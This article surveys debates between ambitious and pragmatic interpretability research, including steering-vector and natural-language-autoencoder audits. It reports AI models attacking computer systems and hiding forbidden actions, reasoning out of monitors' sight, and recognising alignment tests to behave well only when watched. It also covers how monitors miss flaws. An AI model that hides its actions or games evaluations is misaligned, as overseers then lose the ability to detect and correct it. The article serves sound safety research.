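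One reason is that developers may become less able to detect problems by reading what models write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Monitoring internal activations could partly make up for this. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led to such behaviour and cannot wait for a complete theory.

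### The case for ambitious work

Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger instead of adding print statements to a program. Each print statement gives a little information and can mislead, whereas a debugger can quickly reveal several false assumptions at once. He also expects advanced AI to differ greatly from current models, so a method that works for reasons nobody understands could stop working without warning.

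He disagrees that ambitious work lacks a way to measure progress. Researchers can replace activations with values predicted from a written explanation, or apply causal scrubbing, and measure how much performance the model loses. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of, so he sees much room to improve before the lack of a perfect definition becomes the main obstacle. Cammarata is more optimistic about existing networks because he thinks most of their neurons are already legible.

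A reply to Gao's post questions whether the goal is attainable, because answering any question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that could change the answer. Strong but fallible arguments are more realistic, but then it becomes unclear how the work differs from pragmatic work. Another reply defends ambitious work by arguing that training or selecting models against a warning signal also favors models that hide it. If developers understood the cause of a problem, they might be able to fix it without relying so heavily on the signal.

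Simon and colleagues argue for a different kind of theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would predict broad statistics of training and internal representations, aiming for accurate average predictions instead of worst-case bounds. They hope it will identify the variables that matter in large models. This could help interpretability researchers, and also regulators, who have difficulty regulating a technology that nobody can describe clearly.

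### Judging a method by its results

Nanda and colleagues' main example of useful work without full understanding is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing alignment tests had found no misaligned behaviour, but the model often recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers derived a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did not work better than this simple vector.

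Showing that the original result of zero was unreliable did not require a circuit or a general definition of faithfulness. But the 8 per cent figure is evidence about untested behaviour only if the vector removed awareness of the test and did not cause misbehaviour in some other way. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size would be one useful control. Interpreting the figure requires evidence about one variable and one intervention, which is much less than an explanation of the whole model.

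Natural language autoencoders raise the same issue. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. In principle, the two models could use "cat" to mean "dog" and reconstruct the activation equally well, so low reconstruction error does not show that the words have their usual meaning. Both models start as copies of the model being studied, which makes ordinary meanings more likely.

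The researchers therefore also tested whether the descriptions help with audits. On a benchmark in which agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the descriptions outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data. In a real audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. This audit had no planted answer to check the findings against, so the researchers corroborated them with other methods.

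A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the description can contain made-up thoughts of the kind an auditor is looking for. This may be acceptable for generating leads, because the auditor can check each one. It is a bigger problem when a monitor reports nothing unusual, because the auditor then has no lead to check. Tests with planted flaws can measure how often the monitor misses them, but applying that rate to a new model assumes that its real flaws are about as easy to detect as the planted ones.
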